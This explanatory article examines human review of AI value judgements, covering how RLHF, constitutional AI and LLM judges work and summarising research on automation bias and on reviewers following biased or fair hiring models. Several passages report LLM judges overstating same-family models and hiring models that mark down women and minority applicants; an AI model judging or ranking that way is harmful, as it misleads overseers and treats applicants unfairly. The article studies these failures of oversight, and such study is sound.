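# Human oversight of AI value judgements: automation bias and the limits of human review

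## What does a person do when reviewing an AI's value judgements?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check, correct or stop what the system does. This is harder when the system makes value judgements, which are judgements about what is fair, harmful, acceptable or better that facts alone do not settle. A chatbot makes a value judgement when it refuses a request, as does a moderation system when it labels a post hateful or a hiring tool when it puts one applicant above another. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text and are then trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and score things.

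People who worry about such judgements often ask for a human reviewer to check the output before or after it takes effect. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says this person's tasks are to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and intervene if necessary. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. Whether a reviewer helps depends largely on what kind of mistake they are looking for.

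### Factual errors and contestable judgements

When an LLM gives the wrong year for a treaty, a reviewer can look the year up, and two competent reviewers will make the same correction. Reviewers can seldom check value judgements this way. Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies train chatbots. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asked readers which poem was better. He contrasted this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a plain right answer that a reviewer can look up.

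The same difficulty arises when more is at stake than a poem. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for jokes about a religious group, and the company has told its raters (people it pays to score or compare answers) to reward answers that avoid harm and respect free speech. Both principles apply to the request, and they conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes the rater's task as interpreting the request, working out which principles it touches, deciding which takes priority, and only then picking an answer. The written principles do not specify which should take priority. If raters keep choosing the helpful answer over the cautious one, helpfulness becomes the higher priority in practice, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

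People who review an AI's value judgements must sometimes apply principles that don't give a clear answer, a problem lawyers have long faced. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares training AI models with judging and borrows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but whether it bans a child's pedal car depends on examples and purposes that the word "vehicles" does not supply. A longer rule would still leave cases that nobody foresaw. On Hart's account, when rules and precedents don't settle a case, the court must weigh the competing interests itself. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls raters' version of this leeway "alignment discretion", meaning the latitude they have to decide which behaviour is "better" under the stated principles. Its analysis of two public sets of ratings found excessive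 discretion.

Some answers are still better than others. Almost everybody agrees that a chatbot should refuse to help with a poisoning, and most value judgements depend on facts that a reviewer can check. Someone reviewing a single output therefore often has to correct the facts and also judge how the AI weighed the competing considerations, and can easily do the first and feel that they have done both.

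### A recruiter and a ranked list

Hiring involves both jobs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that recruiters increasingly use LLMs to assess candidates and rank applicants, sometimes for a one-off decision and sometimes at scale in a company's recruitment process.

Suppose a company advertises for a backend software engineer, someone who writes the parts of an application that run on a server. The job requires backend experience, the ability to build interfaces through which programs exchange data, knowledge of databases, and practice in automated testing. Forty people apply. An LLM reads the résumés, ranks the applicants, and gives a short reason for each ranking. A recruiter looks over the list and approves it, and the company invites the top five to interview.

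Say the model has ranked one applicant, Anna, above another, Ben. The model's stated reasons include Anna's three years of work in the programming language Go and a two-year gap in Ben's employment. The recruiter can check both facts against the résumés in a minute, but can't check in the same way whether the gap should count against Ben. Evidence might show that people with gaps do the job slightly worse, or no worse, and the recruiter should take that into account. But if Ben spent the two years looking after a dying parent, someone still has to decide whether it is fair to mark him down for it, which hiring statistics can't settle. The ranking also depends on trade-offs that the stated reasons may leave out, such as how much testing experience makes up for a missing year of server-side work.

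Specialists do not always agree on such judgements either. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of LLM hiring tools, asked 15 experts to confirm how well its test résumés suited the jobs they were written for. The average agreement score was 81%, even though the research team had designed the résumés to make the relevant qualifications stand out.

### Three points at which people review

A person can step in while a company trains the model, while somebody uses it, or when somebody examines its behaviour as a whole.

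Raters work during training, usually long before any employer has seen the product. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Combined with tens of thousands of other choices, that choice shapes how the model will treat all applicants, though it doesn't directly decide the outcome for any of them.

The recruiter works at the point of use and sees one list at a time. The EDPS regards this as the most consequential moment for oversight, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. Some laws require a person at this stage. But the EDPS points out that if the recruiter accepts the ranking mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves.

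An auditor examines how the system behaves over many cases. *Can AI Judge You?* started with 14 job descriptions from five sectors of the Indian labour market and generated a baseline résumé for each, containing only the required qualifications. It then varied particular required or preferred qualifications while keeping the rest fixed, which gave 15 versions for each job and 210 résumés in all. Four LLMs each assessed every résumé 20 times, for a total of 16,800 assessments. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* proposes a similar exercise for freelance work, using a method that labour economists apply to human recruiters. The exercise varies details such as skills, daily rates and working arrangements, and tests whether the model's apparent weighting of them differs between social groups.

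An audit can find patterns across many rankings that no recruiter could find from a single list. If a model tends to place women one rank below equally qualified men, each ranking will still look reasonable, because either candidate could defensibly be placed higher. But an auditor who knows that the system is fair on average cannot tell from that whether it was fair to Ben.

### How human ratings train a model

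The ratings enter the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company first trains a model to answer questions. It then collects ratings and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. Finally, it adjusts the original model until its answers score well with the reward model.

The model produces two answers to a request such as "rank these applicants and explain", and a rater picks one. After many such choices on many kinds of request, the company trains the reward model to score an answer to a request with a single number. Under a standard formula, the forecast probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a forecast of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the forecasts fit the raters' actual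 choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model usually limits the changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is used because the training signal should reflect human preferences, but asking people every time is too expensive.

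Much of a rater's judgement is lost before training. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters record the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to a choice of A or B. A rater who slightly preferred one shortlist and a rater who found the other outrageous would be recorded the same way. The preferred answer may also be a bad one, since it only had to beat the alternative on the screen. And the reward model will score a shortlist even if no rater ever compared two shortlists, by extending what it learned from other requests.

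Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, identify two strong assumptions behind the method: that raters recognise a good answer, and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Both are open to doubt, especially the first when raters are assessing value judgements.

### Written principles and LLM judges

Companies can also have a model do some of the rating. The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in 2022. The company writes a list of principles, called the constitution. The model drafts an answer, checks it against one of the principles (for instance, that answers should not encourage violence) and rewrites it. It repeats this several times, and the company trains it on the final drafts. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and uses a principle to pick the better one in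 each pair. The company trains a reward model on these picks, as it would on a human rater's, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

People still make value judgements under this scheme, but they make far fewer of them, and they make them earlier, when they write the list of principles. Caputo sees advantages in this. A company can change a principle without retraining thousands of raters, and the public can read and debate the principles, which it can't do with the private choices of anonymous workers. The early constitution drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The question of whose values go in remains, because developers write the policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted the public, but Caputo finds that neither has fully built the results into its models. Another concern is technical, since the company now has to get two models right,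 with one overseeing the other.

A language model that scores or reviews another model's output is called an LLM judge. Engineers use LLM judges to produce training data, to compare finished models, and to check individual answers in use. The judge's instructions can look very much like a form for a human assessor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models received a résumé, a job description and a scale on which 7 meant strong alignment in most areas, 5 meant that the applicant met some of the key requirements and 3 meant limited relevance. Other judges work from a rubric, a checklist for one particular request. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require the answer to list exactly five artefacts and to convey a sense of intrigue, although only the first can be checked by counting.

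### People or machines

The case for letting machines supply more of these judgements rests on cost, speed and consistency. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and a machine's less than a cent. A model can also score forty résumés within minutes. As Caputo sets out the case for consistency, human reviewers bring different backgrounds to the same words and get tired and distracted, while one model applied throughout gives fairly predictable feedback. An applicant whose résumé is read fortieth has reason to prefer the model. But models are not fully consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* used 20 repeat assessments of each résumé to account for answers that vary from one run to the next, even with the models' deliberate randomness turned down to zero.

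The argument for human reviewers is partly that people can be held accountable. Ben can ask the recruiter for an explanation, her employer can discipline her and a court can question her, but these measures have little effect on a model. She also has a stake in the result, because she will share an office with whoever gets the job and may one day be an applicant herself. Caputo adds that different people read a principle differently, and their range of readings may cover unusual cases that a single model's reading of the core meaning leaves out. However, accountability can become a pretence, and the EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect responsibility for what the system decides.

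Both human reviewers and AI models are biased. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that LLMs sorted résumés decently but showed significant demographic biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that LLM judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. Lambert notes that human raters favour long answers, flattery and a good opening. Still, his rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but low in bias, and machine ratings are the reverse. Noise tends to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a bias shared by all the ratings does not. The rule concerns training data, however, and may not hold for a single recruiter reviewing a list.

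A person and a model can catch each other's mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safety measures that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times, but if their failures coincide perfectly, the ten are no better than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the larger models from one company tend to err alike, so a model from the same family as the one ranking résumés is a poor second opinion. A recruiter is a better one only if she forms her own view. If she reads the model's reasons before the résumés, her mistakes may come to resemble the model's.

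## Why do reviewers accept what a machine tells them?

If a recruiter sees the model's ranking before she assesses the candidates, she starts her own assessment from it. She may still read all forty résumés carefully, or she may skim the top five and approve the list. Psychologists have studied this behaviour since the 1990s, beginning with pilots who used automated systems that monitored the flight and recommended actions.

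### Errors of commission and omission

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea of automation bias from that research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives their definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person uses the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of consulting the evidence.

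This leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as when the recruiter invites the top-ranked applicant although his résumé shows no backend experience. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the model might rank a strong applicant thirty-first because her old employer used an odd job title, and the recruiter might never open her résumé.

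Medicine took up the idea as hospitals adopted software that suggests diagnoses and prescriptions. For *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) retrieved 13,821 papers and selected 74. According to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026), the pooled result was that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. That is a relative increase, so if clinicians would misjudge 20 cases in 100 on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. Goddard and colleagues also noted that most studies found better overall performance with the software than without it. This makes the new errors easy to overlook.

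Effects are much larger in some single experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, and the AI was simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in a real clinic.

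In the same experiment, inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors than their senior colleagues, but omission errors were similar at every level. Romeo and Conti (2025) report this result in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In another group of experiments in the review, people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. This matters for a recruiter who reads only the top five résumés, because she can't notice a mistake lower down the list.

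### Complacency, justified trust and aversion

Researchers also write about complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. They disagree about how it differs from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. By that distinction, the recruiter who overlooks the thirty-first applicant is complacent, but by Mosier's definition she shows automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. For someone designing a review process, the practical difference is between a reviewer who doesn't look and one who looks but still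 gives the machine too much weight, because a second look helps only the first.

Accepting a machine's advice is often sensible. Suppose a tool gets 96 rankings in 100 right and a recruiter working alone gets 80. If she usually can't tell which four are wrong, she does best to follow the tool, and she'll then accept the four bad rankings too. Her trust is justified, but it still produces commission errors. These errors show automation bias only if she had evidence against the ranking and gave it too little weight, or if she could easily have found some and didn't look.

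Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 people classified aircraft with an AI's help. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject its recommendations, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it the right amount. In another study, people who saw a system's weaknesses early made fewer errors, but then underestimated what it could do.

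What people say about machines is a poor guide to how they use them. In one of the reviewed experiments, radiologists rated advice lower when it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Klingbeil and colleagues ran a game in which 319 people decided whether to cooperate with a partner, given the partner's past behaviour and a piece of advice. Participants relied more on the advice when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human expert", even where it contradicted the information in front of them. One theory in the literature holds that people trust machines with calculation and prefer humans for social, emotional or ethical questions, but that alone would lead reviewers of value judgements to err mostly towards rejecting the machine's advice.

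### Why people stop checking

The oldest explanation is that thinking takes effort and people try to do less of it. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to process all the information they have. A recommendation also acts as an anchor, a starting point that later thinking stays close to. When Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Reliance also varies with trust. In a study of 223 dermatologists that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance, whether or not the reliance was appropriate.

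Early research emphasized divided attention more. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do for a pilot. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't cure it. Later work found automation bias even in people who had only one task, so it could also affect a recruiter reading a list. Romeo and Conti attribute the bias in single-task settings to mental load and, above all, to the difficulty of verifying that the machine is right.

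Value judgements are the hardest to verify. Nothing confirms, for example, that the recruiter weighed the gap in Ben's employment correctly, and the model's ranking already provides an answer.

Workload makes automation bias worse, though not uniformly. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once, are at the end of a shift, and are using a system that has generally been reliable. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 participants, having less time to decide made people stick closer to the AI's suggestions. On a spatial reasoning task, however, they resisted the suggestions even under time pressure.

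Reviewers check a system less carefully when it is reliable. A recruiter who has approved two hundred sound rankings has learned that checking finds nothing, and she learns this faster when the system is better. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, when this habit is tested. The habit is also hard to unlearn in hiring because recruiters seldom find out about the mistakes they approved. A rejected applicant never does the job, so nobody finds out that he would have done it well.

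Language models' fluent, confident writing may be another cause of automation bias, because readers can mistake confidence for evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an LLM showed automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, but this does not establish that fluency caused the bias. Romeo and Conti found that explanations from an AI often raise people's trust without improving their decisions, which suggests that persuasive wording could do the same.

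The remaining possible explanation is diffuse responsibility. People who share a decision with a machine may feel that the machine is partly to blame for the outcome. If so, making people answerable should make them check more, but the results conflict. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which responsibility for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In another simulator experiment, two-person crews showed the bias as often as single decision makers. *Check the box!* itself tested responsibility with 93 participants, and Romeo and Conti report that stressing it had no significant effect on how thoroughly people verified the recommendations. They conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. Telling recruiters that the decision is theirs is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

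### Cognitive surrender

More recent experiments concern chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. In three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, participants answered seven puzzles of a type that invites a quick wrong answer. The best-known example asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

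Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and, on others, the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident rationale. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on a little over half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

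In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The table below shows the share of correct answers. Its last two columns include puzzles on which people could have asked the chatbot but chose not to.

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
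| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback helped a good deal, but people still did much better on puzzles where the chatbot was right than on those where it was wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly as people saw more wrong answers. A reviewer's feeling that she checked properly is therefore weak evidence that she did. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to accept its wrong answers.

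The 79.8% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and those who worked alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have written the same thing without it. People may also have asked it mostly when they were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage, and it's still large. But averaging the two chatbot columns of the first experiment gives about 51%, so people did slightly better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with none.

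Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from automation bias. They take automation bias to concern particular errors of omission and commission, and surrender to be a wider habit of dependence in which people stop deliberating. Their experiments recorded answers, confidence and use of the chatbot, from which they infer that people had stopped deliberating. Following the chatbot's wrong answer is a commission error whichever term is used. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone managing people, but the experiments used seven puzzles with known answers, which are very different from management decisions. Shaw and Nave allow that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

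### Measuring reliance

Researchers most often measure automation bias as over-reliance, the rate at which people accept wrong recommendations. They have to measure under-reliance, the share of correct recommendations that people reject, separately. Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything shows no over-reliance.

In the third chatbot experiment, people who consulted the chatbot without a bonus or feedback accepted 80.0% of its wrong answers and rejected 12.4% of its right ones. With a bonus and feedback, they accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.8% of the right ones. Both errors fell, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure reduced accuracy but hardly changed acceptance of wrong answers, which was 72.3%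 with it and 74.6% without it. This is one reason to doubt that haste always increases deference.

These rates require an answer key, which many value judgements lack. Without one, researchers can still measure how far advice moves people. They usually use the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If the recruiter scores Ben 60 out of 100, sees the model's 40 and settles on 45, she has moved 15 points of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its score. The weight measures the model's influence, but whether the model deserved that much influence remains open to argument.

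The choice of task may explain some of the conflicts in the literature. Much of the strongest evidence for automation bias comes from medical images and puzzles. Three studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias. They concerned employment decisions about teachers, police officers' assessments of incidents, and mental health diagnoses, and participants tended to accept advice that fitted what they already believed, a pattern called selective adherence. Romeo and Conti reply that radiologists in another study followed AI advice despite their stated reluctance. This is a weak reply, because reading an X-ray differs from deciding whether to end a teacher's contract. People bring stronger opinions to the second task, and those opinions may lead them to reject the machine's advice as well as accept it. The review also can't establish how common over-reliance is, because its search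 terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance" but not "algorithm aversion".

### An invented example

How much each of the two error rates matters depends on how often the machine is wrong. In an invented example, a hiring tool produces 1,000 rankings, of which 40 are wrong. A recruiter reviews them all, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns 5% of the good ones. She fixes 24 bad rankings and leaves 16, but she also spoils 48 of the 960 good ones, so her review raises the number of errors from 40 to 64.

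This doesn't mean that the review was worthless, because the errors may not be equally bad. Review prevented 24 errors that would otherwise have stood, and created 48 wrong overrides. It pays if 24 missed errors cost more than 48 wrong overrides, that is, if a missed error costs more than twice as much. More generally, the break-even ratio is the number of good rankings overturned divided by the number of bad ones caught. A better tool raises it:

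| | 40 rankings wrong | 10 rankings wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rankings caught | 24 | 6 |
| Bad rankings missed | 16 | 4 |
| Good rankings overturned | 48 | about 50 |
| Errors after review | 64 | about 54 |
| Break-even ratio | 2 | about 8 |

The recruiter is equally skilled in both columns. With the better tool, she has fewer errors to find but could still spoil almost as many good rankings. The calculation also leaves out her time, which would raise the threshold further.

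A recruiter who approved nearly everything would leave fewer errors in total. If she caught only 20% of the bad rankings and overturned 1% of the good ones, about 42 errors would remain, well below the careful recruiter's 64. But she would have let through 32 of the 40 bad rankings, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is wrong with them. To the applicants, losing an interview to a wrong override is usually as bad as losing it to the model's mistake, so the ratio between the two harms is near 1 and the careful recruiter does worse in both columns. The case for having a recruiter review the list depends on some of the model's errors being far worse than ordinary misjudgements, such as marking people down for their ethnicity, and on her being able to spot those errors.

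## Do human reviewers catch unfair decisions?

Suppose the hiring model has learned to mark applicants down for being women or foreign. The recruiter who checks its list may go along with it, so the applicants lose out despite human review. If the company instead buys a model that ignores gender and nationality, the recruiter may override its recommendations and put her own preferences back into the result. Following a biased model and overriding a fair one are separate failures, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, training recruiters to distrust the software may also make them quicker to reject its recommendations when they are fair.

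Researchers can measure both failures by building the bias into the model themselves, since they then know what a reviewer should have caught.

### A fair model and a biased one

In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

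The applicants were 528 members of the public in the same two countries, who had done two tasks some months earlier. The first task represented a job. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and on average they got 61 right. The second, a trust game, represented a loan. Each person received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They could then send back anything from 0 to 300 units, and on average they sent back 108. The team also recorded each person's age, gender, nationality, education and income, and gave each an "interview score" based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

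The team used these data to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict whether an applicant would finish in the top 30% on the relevant task. The two "generic" models used all six characteristics, and the two "fair" models used all but gender and nationality. The team removed these two characteristics because software designed to correct bias had not given satisfactory results for both at once. Removing them lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.5% in both hiring and lending. All four accuracy figures are probably too high, because the team kept no separate data for a final test. A model that rejected everybody would have been right 70% of the time.

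Removing gender from the inputs does not guarantee that a model treats men and women alike, because other inputs, such as income, can partly stand in for gender. But the difference between the two versions was large. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The team assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to decide with a fair model and 477 to decide with a generic one. All of them first rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and said which type of applicant they preferred. Those with a model then saw its preferences in the same format. The team told users of the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair model that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate, but removing those two inputs does not justify so strong an assurance.

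Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen listed both applicants' six characteristics side by side and, for professionals who had a model, showed its grade for each characteristic. In the team's example, applicant A gets a double plus for being male and applicant B a double minus for being female, so the discrimination is visible on the screen.

Each recruiter's and banker's pay depended on one of their choices. Recruiters earned 4 units for every sum their hire had got right, and the hire received a wage of 100 units. Bankers earned whatever their borrower had sent back. The average recruiter made €6.00 and the average banker €4.40. They had a financial reason to pick a productive applicant or a trustworthy borrower, but none to be fair.

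### Following a biased machine

The team measured discrimination by estimating how much each difference between two applicants changed the chance of choosing one of them, with the other characteristics held constant. For example, if the estimate for gender were a hypothetical 0.05, a woman competing with an otherwise identical man would be chosen 55% of the time. The table shows the direction of the estimates in each condition.

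| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Without a model, the professionals favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. They had also rated gender as the least important of the six characteristics. With the generic model, they favoured men. They knew that the model used gender and could see that it lowered women's grades, but their choices still shifted towards its grades.

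The professionals did not follow the model closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those who had a model earned no more than those who didn't.

Yet the generic model's small influence always ran against women, and over thousands of choices that was enough to reverse the average.

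The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, but they barely followed either, so they had little room to show a preference. The result suggests that the promise of fairness did not make them trust the model more. It is weaker evidence that oversight alone is insufficient, although EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, presents it as a striking sign of this.

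People followed biased recommendations far more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. The team wrote the work histories with ChatGPT, asked 40 other people to rate how qualified each candidate looked, and kept the histories with the closest ratings. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated their race.

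Each participant compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates under four conditions: no recommendations, neutral recommendations, moderately biased recommendations and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias was based on tests of real language models, which favoured White men over Black men about 83% of the time for both high-paid and low-paid jobs. In the severe condition, all the candidates recommended for a given job came from the same group. The bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status for some participants and contradicted them for others.

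Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, people picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they picked candidates from the favoured group up to 90% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices closely followed the AI's bias when it was moderate, and were only slightly less biased than the AI when it was severe. Previous hiring experience made no difference. People's opinions of the recommendations did, but even those who thought them poor or unimportant could be influenced by the AI's bias in some circumstances.

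Several things could explain why the Americans followed the machine so much more than the Europeans did. Wilson and colleagues deliberately matched the candidates, so little but the recommendation separated them. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview score, and had just written down which of these they cared about. They had also been warned that the generic model might discriminate. The two experiments differ in all of these ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

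The matched résumés also made each choice easy to defend. A recruiter who can't choose between two good candidates loses nothing by letting the software decide, and only an audit of many lists would show that the software broke every tie the same way.

Participants also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that estimates how readily a person links a group with an idea, in this case race with status. Taking the test before reading the résumés seemed to help. Participants who did so were 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype than those who took it afterwards. The test may have worked by letting people know that the study was about race, and the effect of that reminder could fade during a year of ordinary hiring.

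### Overriding a fair one

The Joint Research Centre's professionals favoured women when deciding alone but favoured neither sex when using the fair model, so men gained from its use. Their nationality bias remained. The fair model gave applicants no credit for being German, but 60% of the professionals had said that they preferred German applicants. German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality, and they kept acting on that preference even when they could see the model's neutral grades.

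Gaudeul and colleagues had also worried that a fair model might make biased people better at discriminating. A recruiter who prefers men but isn't sure which applicant is stronger risks hiring the weaker one if she follows that preference. If a reliable model rates them as equally good, she can pick the man without that risk. The team compared how strongly people's stated preferences predicted their choices with the fair model, with the generic model and with no model. The link was equally strong in all three conditions, so the fair model neither increased nor reduced the influence of prejudice.

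Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for hour-long interviews and small workshops, in which they replayed parts of the experiment and explained their choices. They saw their job as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put the company first. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge what they called soft qualities. They believed they could assess an applicant's particular situation better than a model could. They also complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

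The volunteers' account helps explain why good intentions don't prevent unfair overrides, though 13 people can't show how common these attitudes are. A recruiter who moves Ben up the list because she knows why he was out of work is using information the model lacks. A recruiter who moves someone up because he seems like a good fit may believe she is doing the same, when she has actually noticed that he resembles her. Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers favour candidates like themselves. The 14 specialists in fair AI who discussed the results with the team wanted someone to review the overrides as well as the recommendations.

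### How close the experiment came to real hiring

The experiment left out much of what recruiters do. The professionals never read a résumé or met an applicant, and they were hiring people to add up numbers. Those who took part in the follow-up thought the set-up was relevant to their jobs, but objected to the choice of characteristics and to how the model's grades were presented. The professionals in the experiment also had the grades on screen when they made their decisions, so their task was closer to that of a recruiter who ranks applicants with a model's help than to that of an official who reviews a finished decision on appeal.

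Telling participants about the bias was the least realistic part of the design, since employers seldom get a warning that their software discriminates. If the warning made the generic model easier to resist, as it should have, an undisclosed bias would do more damage in practice. But the warning may also have encouraged recruiters to follow the model. The team had told them that the model used gender to predict performance, and was paying them for performance, so a recruiter could reasonably conclude that men were better at the sums and favour them.

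She would then be discriminating deliberately, not because she trusted a machine too much. The European Commission's description of the project includes the question of whether people use AI to discriminate knowingly or because they have too much or too little confidence in it. The answer affects the remedy, because training can help a recruiter who relies on the software by mistake but won't stop one who discriminates on purpose. Participants' choices alone aren't enough to tell whether they discriminated knowingly, but the interviews, in which people deferred to their employers' interests, suggest that some did. A real recruiter also faces discrimination law, which no participant had to worry about.

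### Advice that matches a prejudice

Selective adherence would be worse than either failure alone, because the reviewer would accept the machine's biased recommendations when she shared the bias and overrule its fair ones when she disagreed with them.

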